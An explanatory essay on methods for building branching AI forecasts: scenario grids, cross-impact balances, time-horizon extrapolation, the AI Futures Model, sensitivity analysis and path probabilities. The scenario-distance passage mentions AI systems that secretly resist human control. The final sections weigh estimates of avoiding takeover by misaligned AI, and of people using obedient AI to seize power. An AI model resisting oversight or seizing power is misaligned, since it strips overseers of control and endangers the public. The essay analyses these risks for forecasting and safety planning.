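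Six scores on a five-point scale can combine in 5⁶ = 15,625 ways, and the table contains only five of them. The real 2030 will almost certainly match none of those five. If it scored 3, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 3, for example, it would lie between "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy".

This is why the five scenarios cannot have probabilities that add up to 100 percent. An expert might reasonably give a 50 percent chance to a future like "Augmented Growth", 40 percent to one like "Transformation Economy" and 30 percent to one like "Open Frontier". These three alone add up to 120 percent, because a single future can resemble two scenarios at once. If a future had to match one of the five rows exactly, the probabilities would add up to almost zero.

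A forecaster could give the scenarios probabilities that add up to one by assigning every possible set of scores to the nearest scenario, with a rule for ties. Each probability would then apply to a whole region of futures, and the published story would be just one example from that region. The forecaster could instead assign probabilities based on capability alone, since the office groups its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. These groups would not overlap if their boundaries were clear.

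### Grids and single scales

A *two-axis grid* reduces the combinations at the start. The author picks two uncertainties, uses them as the axes of a chart and writes a story for each quadrant. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) presents four futures for employment based on advances in AI and trends in talent. If both axes have a clear cutoff, every possible future falls into exactly one quadrant, so the author can give the quadrants probabilities that add up to one. Four stories are also easier to remember than ten.

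The weakness is that each quadrant contains very different worlds. If the centre had used automated research and a multilateral agreement as its axes, its 210 combinations would have divided like this:

| | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Research automated | 96 | 72 |
| Research not automated | 24 | 18 |

Both endings of "Arms Race", the war and the long standoff, would fall in the top right quadrant, so the author would have to leave one out. A grid therefore works best when two uncertainties matter much more than the rest. It works poorly when the two are closely related, because one or two quadrants will describe nearly impossible futures.

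Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reduce the possibilities even further, to a single scale, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD. They score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and robotics, which gives almost two million possible combinations of scores. They assume that the abilities continue to improve at roughly their present rates relative to one another. Their four scenarios therefore differ mainly in how fast AI improves overall: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

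Each scenario has two variants for readers who doubt that assumption. In the variant "Simple AI Agents", progress largely stalls, but AI gets better at monitoring its own work, so its score for metacognition and critical thinking rises from 2 to 3 while the other eight scores stay the same. Such a variant takes half a page instead of another full scenario, and longer narratives could cover less likely profiles in the same way.

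The researchers do not give the scenarios probabilities and say the set is not exhaustive. For example, progress might be rapid until 2027 and then stop, which fits none of the four descriptions. If the scenarios were defined only by how capable AI is in 2030, they would cover this case, but they would no longer describe how the world got there.

Part of the scale was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026, because the researchers' information ended in October 2025. For the stalled scenario, they assumed that AI's time horizon would level off at twice its level at the time, so that in 2030 AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a person four hours. According to METR measurements cited by the Government Office for Science, the time horizon had already reached 12 hours by February 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper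 describes.

### Scoring how parameters affect one another

Excluding a pair is an all-or-nothing judgement, but most influences only make a combination more or less likely. A treaty, for instance, may make an arms race less likely without ruling it out. *Cross-impact balances*, a method that the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, accounts for these weaker influences. As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts score how strongly each value of a parameter promotes or inhibits every value of the others, drawing on published research, experts or their own experience.

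The scores in this example are invented. A positive score favours a yes in that column, and a negative score of the same size favours a no equally strongly.

| If this is the case | Companies automate AI research | US–China rivalry escalates | A multilateral agreement is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated | – | +2 | +1 |
| Research not automated | – | −2 | −1 |
| Rivalry escalates | +1 | – | −3 |
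| Rivalry does not escalate | 0 | – | +2 |
| Agreement in force | −1 | −2 | – |
| No agreement | +1 | +1 | – |

To test a scenario, the author adds up the scores that each parameter receives from the others. A positive total favours yes and a negative total favours no. In an arms race, companies automate research, rivalry escalates and there is no agreement. The totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for automated research, 2 + 1 = 3 for rivalry and 1 − 3 = −2 for an agreement. All three match the scenario, so it is *consistent*. The only other consistent combination is restraint, in which an agreement is in force, rivalry does not escalate and companies do not automate research. Each of the remaining six combinations has at least one total that does not match.

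One scenario fails by a single point. In it, an agreement is in force, rivalry does not escalate and companies still automate research, but automation's total score is −1, which favours no automation. Suppose the author decides that an agreement would have no effect on automation, because governments would license some companies to continue, and changes the score for that effect from −1 to 0. The total is then a tie, which counts as consistent under the rule in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026). The scenario becomes the third future to pass the test, and it closely resembles "Licensed Utopia", one of the centre's published endings. Nobody can know such scores to within one point, so authors should vary them before dropping a scenario.

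The matrix can also suggest where to put a branch point. Suppose companies have automated AI research, but rivalry has not escalated and governments have not signed an agreement. Escalation and an agreement each have a total score of 3, so the matrix favours both equally. If rivalry escalates first, the total for an agreement becomes negative and the world settles into the arms race. If governments sign an agreement first, the total for automation becomes negative, companies stop automating research, and the world settles into restraint. The shared trunk could therefore end when research is automated, and the branches could differ in which development comes first.

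*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* turns this idea into a simulation. It runs a matrix many times from 2025 to 2050 with random variation, and each run produces a sequence of linked scenarios. This is closer to a branching forecast than the basic method, which only produces a list of end states.

The main drawback is the number of judgements required. The centre's nine parameters would have needed 288 scores. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of global crises with 11 parameters and 45 values between them, which would need about 1,800 scores. The values can be combined in 4.05 million ways, but very few of these combinations are stable enough to persist. This reduces the number of combinations far more than the centre's rules did, but the institute admits that some influences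 were too uncertain to judge accurately.

Looking for stable states also suits some parts of an AI forecast better than others. A scenario in which AI improves every few months passes through many situations that could not last and so would fail a stability test. Authors could use cross-impact balances to choose their endings, where it matters whether a situation could persist, and write the earlier years without the method.

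### Testing the finished set

A simple test of *coverage* is to check where futures from outside the set would belong. These can come from a random sample of the surviving combinations or from another organisation's scenarios. In the British set, "Take-Off" is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. Officials who want to plan for very capable AI in a cooperative world would need a scenario from outside the set, perhaps "Diplomacy" from Özcan and colleagues. The Government Office for Science itself points out another gap, a future in which AI is highly capable but few organisations adopt it.

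The British set and the centre's also both lack a scenario in which powerful open models are widely available and do little harm. "Open Frontier" is the only British scenario with a distribution score above 3, and its security score is 2. The centre deliberately left out a future with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. Its closest alternative is "A Bright Winter", the milder ending of "Plateau", where open models do little harm, but companies have mostly released older or smaller ones. A government deciding whether to restrict open models could learn a lot from both sets about the dangers, but very little about a world in which restrictions would be a mistake.

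The British scores also give a rough measure of how distinct the scenarios are. Adding up the differences between two scenarios on all six uncertainties gives a distance from 0 to 24. "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" are furthest apart, at 17, and "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" are closest, at 8. But the sum weights every point equally. The two closest scenarios are similar for an employment ministry, with displacement scores of 4 and 5, but very different for a security ministry, because AI systems are generally safe in one and secretly resist human control in the other. Authors should merge two scenarios only if no intended reader would act differently in one than in the other.

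Even a set that passes both tests can miss something nobody has thought of. Hobbs and colleagues name such "unknown unknowns" as one reason their experts had so little confidence in predictions for 2030. All the procedures described here worsen this problem somewhat, because they remove futures that seem implausible, unstable or unimportant at the time. For example, during the centre's own project, from August 2024 to April 2025, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, and the centre responded by adding an ending to "Take-off" with more developers in more countries.

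Authors can allow for surprises by including a branch for everything else. It doesn't need a story, and it takes whatever probability the other branches leave over. Authors can also pick an excluded combination at random and try to write a believable story about it. If they succeed, they should reconsider the rule that excluded it. The centre excluded escalating rivalry without automated AI research as unrealistic, but "Open Frontier" comes close to that combination. In that scenario, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, while cyberattacks between states drive an escalation and a conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of computing power.

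## Tying branches to a quantitative model

Once authors have chosen their endings, they still need dates and quantities for the events along the way. If AI automates programming in 2028 on one branch and in 2031 on another, some assumption must differ between them. A quantitative model computes such dates from stated assumptions, so readers can see which assumption separates the branches and try other values. Authors can also use the model to check whether they have packed ten years of progress into a single year.

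### A calculation by hand

The simplest useful model relies on AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace,

time to a milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon).

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 125 times as long. The base-2 logarithm of 125 is about seven, so AI needs about seven more doublings to get from 16 hours to a working year.

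| Required horizon | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 3 years | 8.6 | 34 months (January 2029) | 60 months (March 2031) |
| 125 years | 13.9 | 56 months (November 2030) | 98 months (May 2034) |

METR found an average doubling time of roughly seven months for 2019 to 2025, and recent estimates are closer to four. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months for 2025, which would bring the one-year horizon forward to about March 2028.

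The starting value of 16 hours is a lower bound at the limit of METR's tests. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Higher readings for newer models would therefore be of little use to an author. If the true figure in March was 32 hours, every date in the table moves one doubling time earlier. Forecasters also often want AI to succeed 80 percent of the time, and a system's 80 percent horizon is shorter than its 50 percent horizon. If it were a quarter as long, the dates would move two doubling times later, or 8 to 14 months.

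A more basic objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI. In those data, horizons are much shorter than on METR's tests, and OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. In the formula, a shorter starting horizon adds a fixed delay. Starting from one hour instead of 16 adds four doublings, or 16 months at the faster pace. Slower growth changes the forecast more, because it lengthens every doubling. However, data on everyday use may understate progress if staff give AI harder work as it improves.

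### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

With steady doubling, AI never reaches the point where it can do tasks of any length, because a finite number of doublings gives a finite horizon. The AI Futures Project expects AI eventually to outperform people at every length of task, so it thinks the trend must at some point shoot up to infinity. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* therefore gave considerable weight to a *superexponential* curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, *n* doublings take

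*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

This is less than 10*d* however large *n* is. If the first doubling takes four months, AI would reach a one-year horizon after 21 months, a 125-year horizon after 31 and an infinite horizon after 40.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized this model in "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", arguing that the shape of the curve largely determined the answer and that the forecasters had little evidence for that shape. If AI's present horizon were one minute instead of 16 hours, the wait for a one-year horizon would rise from 28 months to 67 with steady four-month doublings. On the superexponential curve, it would rise only from 21 months to 33, so the forecast hardly depends on what AI can do now. Titotal also objected that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and that so few data points could support very different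 curves.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, which they would mostly fix, and offered a $500 bounty in thanks. They still held their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The superhuman coder was the model's main milestone, an AI that could do the work of a company's programmers far faster and in many copies.

*AI Futures Model*, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, introduced a replacement for the old model and reported larger errors in it. The old model ignored diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of software research, progress stayed twice as fast forever, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to superhuman coders. With Lifland's median settings, the superexponential version of the old model gave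 January 2027 for superhuman coders, and the new model gave December 2031. The project attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller early boost from AI, and another three years in roughly equal parts to modelling the computing power that experiments need, slower growth in computing power and staff, and revised parameter estimates.

Titotal was right that the old model was weak evidence for a date in 2027. Running it with thousands of different settings would not have exposed the main errors, because every run contained them. The objection about the curve also applies to the replacement model, which still allows superexponential growth. METR researcher Thomas Kwa found that changing the parameter that controls this growth can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

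### How the AI Futures Model works

The new model starts with the leading company's computing power and research staff, which together determine how much research the company can do. Research improves *software efficiency*, the amount of capability developers get from a given amount of computation. Multiplying software efficiency by the computing power used in training gives *effective compute*. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more capable and takes over more of the research, which speeds up the next round of improvements.

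The full model has 33 parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reduces the same feedback loop to eight parameters and two equations:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / *CS*)^*v*)

*S* is software efficiency and *S*′ is its rate of increase, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks.

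People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if it does 99 percent, each gets 100 times as much. Research speeds up much less, because experiments also need computing power. With α = 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, doubling the labour produces about 15 percent more research, and a hundredfold increase produces about 2.5 times as much. The exponent β represents diminishing returns. If it is 0.5, software that is 100 times more efficient improves at a tenth of the earlier percentage rate for the same research effort. Progress accelerates only if automation and new computing power outweigh these diminishing returns.

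The parameter *v* controls how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Across Kwa's range for *v*, effective compute must grow by a factor of about 1,000 to 240 million for AI to go from doing half of research tasks to 99 percent of them. He assumes that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, which multiplies effective compute by 13 a year. If that pace continued, the change would take 2.7 years with the smallest growth requirement and 7.5 years with the largest. An author could turn these two cases into chance branches.

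The full model also distinguishes coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Its main milestones are:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replaces a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete |
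| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The later stages contain a natural chance branch. Once AI has automated research, improvements in its research taste may or may not make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. With median settings, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before if taste is the only thing improving. But the doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of the superhuman researcher, while in others progress stalls until companies add more computing power.

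The 38 percent comes from *Monte Carlo sampling*. The computer draws a value for each parameter from a plausible range, calculates the resulting trajectory, and repeats the process many times. Each trajectory is a *model run*, and together the runs give a distribution of dates. The authors admit that they could base only some of the ranges on data and guessed the rest.

Each forecaster enters his own ranges and then adjusts the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also raised the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the median from his own settings but widened the distribution in both directions.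 Authors who attach a model to their branches should likewise publish both its raw output and their own views, so that readers can see where the two differ.

### How the medians moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had switched to a newer version of METR's tests and added three recently evaluated models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

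How much of Kokotajlo's shift came from the shorter requirement depends on the order in which the author changes the parameters, as the hand calculation shows. From a starting horizon of 16 hours, a three-year requirement and a 5.5-month doubling time give 47 months. A one-year requirement and a four-month doubling time give 28, a saving of 19 months. If the author changes the doubling time first, it saves 13 months and the requirement saves 6. In the opposite order, the requirement saves 9 months and the doubling time 10. One solution is to average over both orders, which here attributes nearly 12 months to the doubling time and 7 or 8 to the requirement. Kokotajlo changed several other things at the same time, so a full breakdown would need many more runs.

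Lifland published a breakdown of his disagreement with Kokotajlo in reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog. With Kokotajlo's median settings, the automated coder arrives in June 2028. Replacing his doubling time with Lifland's delays it to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's 125 years adds another 14 months, which moves the date to December 2029, almost exactly the date from Lifland's own settings. They differ on the required horizon partly because they have different views on how reliable the AI must be and how to count the time for tasks that many people do in parallel. If the horizon doubled steadily every 4.5 months, the same change would add 31 months. The delay is shorter in the full model because it includes accelerating growth, so two forecasters can disagree widely about a parameter and still get similar dates.

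By August the forecasters were looking for an alternative to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement, using AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift, and estimate how fast uplift minus one is doubling, since an uplift of one means no help. In an invented example, AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 33, and the excess over one doubles every five months. The excess must therefore grow from 0.5 to 32, which takes six doublings, or 30 months. The full model then allows for changes in the growth of effective compute, and the doublings get faster as AI approaches complete automation.

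The November update changed the forecasts far more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. In December they had moved their dates about two years later because they expected less help from early AI. If METR is right, that correction was too large, because AI is now speeding up progress more than it did in *AI 2027*.

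Outsiders can't fully check the new estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. METR's range is wide enough that an author could write very different branches for different rates within it. Two years of progress at the old rate would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate, 12 months at twice the rate and 8 months at three times the rate.

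### Davidson's model and GATE

The AI Futures Model follows an older approach that starts with computing power. Tom Davidson's *Full Takeoff Model* and GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, both estimate the computation needed to train AGI by comparison with the human brain. They divide software and hardware research into many tasks and specify how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 20 percent of these tasks to all of them. Research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, although in both models new ideas also get harder to find.

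| | Davidson's model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the requirement | Comparison with the brain | Comparison with the brain | Trends in time horizon, uplift or revenue |
| AI speeds up software research | Yes | Yes | Yes, with research taste modelled separately |
| AI speeds up hardware research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Growth in the wider economy feeds back into AI | Not its focus | Yes | No |

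According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040, but more recent data on computing power and algorithms move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. These dates don't independently confirm one another, because the models share much of their structure and some of their data. Neither model's creators claim that it describes well what happens after AI has fully automated research. The AI Futures Model is most detailed about that period, though Kokotajlo trusts its results on takeoff speed less than its timelines.

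The best model for a branching forecast is often one that contains the parameter on which the branches divide. GATE suits a branch in which AI investment collapses or booms, because it connects AI to the economy, whereas the AI Futures Model would need the forecast's author to supply the change in investment as an input. The AI Futures Model is more useful when the branches differ in research taste, which GATE does not treat as a separate skill. A model of computing power and research effort can estimate how a treaty between two governments would affect AI progress, but it does not directly predict whether they will sign one.

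### Linking the model to the story

Authors can set the parameters first and then narrate the resulting run. In the hand calculation, a doubling time of four months puts a one-year horizon in July 2028, and a doubling time of seven months puts it in April 2030. The authors then have to explain the difference in the story. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that the recent speed-up may have come from companies' rapid expansion, starting in 2024, of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Companies can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training budget. On one branch they find something else to scale up, and on the other progress returns to its older trend.

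To model a decision branch, the author would usually change an input. For example, if a treaty limits new data centres on one branch, computing power grows more slowly on that branch from the date the treaty takes effect. The uncertain parameters keep the same values on both branches.

It is also better to narrate an actual run than to combine the median date of each milestone, because the medians can come from different runs and there may be no run that contains them all. In the AI Futures Model, for instance, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. Taste-driven acceleration at least as sharp as in the model behind *AI 2027* occurs in 17 percent of all simulations, but in about 35 percent of those where superhuman coders arrive in 2027. A fast takeoff therefore deserves more weight in an early branch than in a late one. Kokotajlo isn't sure about this, because a late takeoff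 could draw on the vast computing power that companies had built up by then.

The Centre for Future Generations wrote its stories first and then fitted numbers to them. It gave each scenario a starting growth rate for the year's largest training run, from 2.5 times a year in "Plateau" to 3.5 in "Take-off". It expected growth to slow as companies ran into limits on electricity, chips, data and communication between processors, so it also gave each scenario a slowing factor, from 0.7 in "Plateau" to 0.9 in "Take-off".

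The centre calls this a decrease in the growth rate, which leaves open what the factor multiplies. If it multiplies the whole annual growth factor, growth in "Plateau" goes from 2.5 to 1.75 to 1.23 and then to 0.86, so the largest run shrinks in the fourth year. The factor could instead apply to the growth above one, so that 2.5 becomes 1 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 2.05, or to the exponent, so that it becomes 2.5^0.7 ≈ 1.90. Neither of these ever causes a decline. Starting from the centre's figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for 2024, the largest runs in "Plateau" would be as follows, in units of 10²⁷ operations:

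| Year | Factor multiplies the whole rate | Factor multiplies growth above one | Factor multiplies the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2026 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 2.18 |
| 2027 | 2.47 | 4.09 | 3.42 |
| 2028 | 2.11 | 6.20 | 4.69 |

It seems unlikely that the centre meant to multiply the whole rate. Doing so would make the largest run shrink in the sixth year of "Big AI", a scenario of steady progress, and the centre describes exponential growth slowing down, not reversing. Anyone reusing these numbers should write out the equation, because the choice of interpretation changes the result almost threefold by 2028.

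The table also provides a check on the story. Public models in "Plateau" already exceed 10²⁷ operations by 2027, so its final training run, five times larger, must exceed 5 × 10²⁷, more than any of the three calculations gives for that year. The story is still possible, since a company might gamble on an unusually large run, but the author would have to add that run as a departure from the trend. The centre adds such departures for several other events, including a slowdown in "Hot War" after the invasion of Taiwan.

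Numbers that authors have fitted to a story aren't evidence for it. The centre's charts of automated research rise by about 0.05 to 0.1 points a year in its slow scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in its fast ones because its staff chose those increments. The centre calls the figures demonstrative and advises readers to compare scenarios instead of relying on single values. When the model comes first, its results can conflict with the author's story, and the author then has to change either the story or an assumption. Writing a draft, running a model and revising both would combine the advantages of the two approaches but would take more work.

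### Finding out which parameters matter

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs do. The simplest version changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The hand calculation starts with a four-month doubling time, a one-year requirement and a present horizon of 16 hours, and gives 28 months. Raising the doubling time from 3.5 to 7 months raises the result from 24 to 49 months. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 years raises the result from 28 to 56 months. Raising the present horizon from 8 to 32 hours only lowers the result from 32 to 24 months, so the present horizon is a poor candidate for a branch.

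This method takes little effort and is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how parameters interact. Raising the requirement to 125 years adds 28 months when the horizon doubles every four months and 49 months when it doubles every seven. An author who tested the requirement only at the faster pace would underestimate its effect on a slow branch.

*Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs together and asks how much each contributes to the spread of results. A common measure for an input *X* and a result *Y* is

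share explained by *X* = Var(average of *Y* for each value of *X*) / Var(*Y*),

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the doubling time is four or seven months and the requirement one year or 125 years, with all four combinations equally likely. The results are 28, 49, 56 and 98 months. The requirement explains 57 percent of their variance and the doubling time 38 percent. The remaining 4 percent or so comes from the way the two inputs combine. These shares depend on the ranges. If the author narrows the range for the requirement, the doubling time will explain more.

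Kwa tests his eight-parameter model by setting one parameter at a time, drawing the others from their ranges, and recording the median year in which AI has automated 99 percent of AI research. Slower automation and stronger diminishing returns delay that date most, and the other parameters have modest effects. Even with diminishing returns near the top of his range, the median is 2034. He concludes that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and strong diminishing returns, so an author who wants a late branch without a deliberate slowdown should probably include both.

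The results can also show which disagreements are worth a separate branch. Lifland says that the speed at which AI improves at research taste is by far the most important parameter for takeoff in the AI Futures Model. Replacing Kokotajlo's value of 3.0 with Lifland's 2.1 increases the time between an automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The extra nine months might give a government time to pass a law that it otherwise couldn't.

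Forecasters usually run these tests on their own models. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test the models too, by challenging the main assumptions, publishing the sensitivity analyses and comparing the output with events. The history of the *AI 2027* model supports this proposal, since sensitivity analysis can't test an assumption that nobody thought to vary.

### Finding branches among many runs

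*Scenario discovery*, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in *Thinking inside the box* (2010), starts from an outcome someone cares about, whereas sensitivity analysis starts from the parameters. The analyst runs the model many times, marks the runs that produce the outcome, and searches for simple ranges of parameters that contain most of those runs and few others. Each set of ranges, called a *box*, can become a branch.

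Suppose an official needs to know what would lead to an automated coder within 36 months of March 2026. The table shows the waiting time in months for 30 runs of the hand calculation, each starting from 16 hours.

| Doubling time | Required horizon: 3 months | 1 year | 4 years | 16 years | 64 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 21 | 27 | 33 | 39 |
| 4 months | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 | 52 |
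| 5 months | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| 6 months | 30 | 42 | 54 | 66 | 78 |
| 7 months | 35 | 49 | 63 | 77 | 91 |
| 8 months | 40 | 56 | 72 | 88 | 104 |

Eleven runs meet the deadline. A box with doubling times of up to five months and requirements of up to one year contains six runs, all of them successful. Its *density*, the share of runs in the box that meet the deadline, is 100 percent. Its *coverage*, the share of all successful runs that fall inside the box, is 55 percent. If the box is extended to requirements of up to four years, it contains eight successful runs and one failure, so coverage rises to 73 percent and density falls to 89 percent.

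The larger box would make a good "early automation" branch. The author can describe it in one sentence and take the dates from a typical run inside it. The three successful runs outside the box are also worth examining. In two of them, doublings are slower, but AI with a horizon of only three months is enough to replace programmers. A reader watching only the pace of progress would miss that route, so it might be worth a short variant.

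An analyst can find such boxes by eye when there are only two parameters, but with 33 a computer has to search for them. The search typically starts with the full range of every parameter and repeatedly trims away the slices with the fewest successful runs. It can pick up accidental patterns, so the analyst should test each box on new runs. Analysts also shouldn't treat density as a probability, because the grid includes a 64-year requirement as often as a one-year requirement, and few forecasters would consider them equally likely.

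## Putting probabilities on branches

An author can use a quantitative model to estimate probabilities for some chance branches. If research accelerates sharply in 17 percent of the model's runs, the author can start from 17 percent and adjust. Probabilities for decision branches, such as whether an American president offers China a treaty, have to come from human judgement. The arithmetic for combining these judgements is simple, and mistakes usually arise because forecasters misunderstand what a probability is conditional on, or because how a question describes the future affects their answers.

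### Multiplying along a path

The probability of a complete path is the probability of the trunk multiplied by the probability of each later step, given everything that came before it:

P(path) = P(trunk) × P(branch | trunk) × P(outcome | trunk and branch).

The trunk belongs in the formula because events may depart from it before the branches begin. In *AI 2040*, the United States chooses between the scenario's plans in 2029, a year before AI would have automated AI research. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, give his median for that automation as the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that it will arrive before the year of the choice. Suppose an author gives the trunk a 50 percent chance, Plan A a 10 percent chance if the trunk holds, and humans a 72 percent chance of keeping control under Plan A. The whole path then has a probability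 of 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.72 = 0.036, or 3.6 percent. An author who publishes only the 10 percent should state whether it assumes the trunk holds.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions behind the safety plan that Google published in April 2025 and argues that the plan fails if any of them fails. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold about 43 percent of the time. If instead the first had a 90 percent chance and each later one had a 97 percent chance given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all eight holding would be 0.9 × 0.97⁷, or about 73 percent. Authors should therefore estimate the probability of each condition assuming that the earlier ones hold.

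The essay favors plans that can succeed in more than one way. If a developer had two plans that failed independently and each had a 43 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.57², or about 68 percent. Two plans that relied on the same untested method would offer much less protection.

### Adding across the plans in AI 2040

The overall chance of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. In "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040*, Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under each plan. Hamamoto reports that Lifland's estimates are medians across different ways of carrying out a plan that somebody attempts starting in early 2029. The supplement also adds a Plan C+, in which the government slows companies down through domestic regulation.

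Five of the authors separately estimated how likely each plan is to happen. The table shows the range of their answers. The weights in the third column are illustrative and are not any author's forecast.

| Plan | Authors' odds that it happens | Illustrative weight | Lifland's chance of avoiding takeover | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 10% | 72% | 7.2% |
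| B: sabotage | 8–15% | 12% | 50% | 6.0% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 18% | 45% | 8.1% |
| C: leading company slows down | 10–20% | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 40% | 25% | 10.0% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **39.3%** |

With these weights, the chance of avoiding a takeover is about 39 percent. Moving ten percentage points from Plan D to Plan A raises that chance by 0.10 × (0.72 − 0.25) = 0.047, to 44 percent.

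Avoiding an AI takeover does not guarantee a good outcome. For example, a few people might use obedient AI to seize power. Lifland puts the chance of a "great future" at 42 percent for Plan A, 25 for B and C+, 20 for C and 10 for D. Weighting these as before gives an overall chance of about 20 percent, half the chance of avoiding a takeover.

The ranges in the table can't serve as a forecast by themselves. Their lower ends add up to 54 percent and their upper ends to 125, so a reader who picks a number from each will probably not get a total of 100. Each author's complete set of weights would be more useful. Hamamoto does give the individual figures for Plan D: 50 percent from Thomas Larsen, who led the project, 30 each from Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean, 28 from Ryan Greenblatt and 25 from Lifland. All five consider it the most likely plan.

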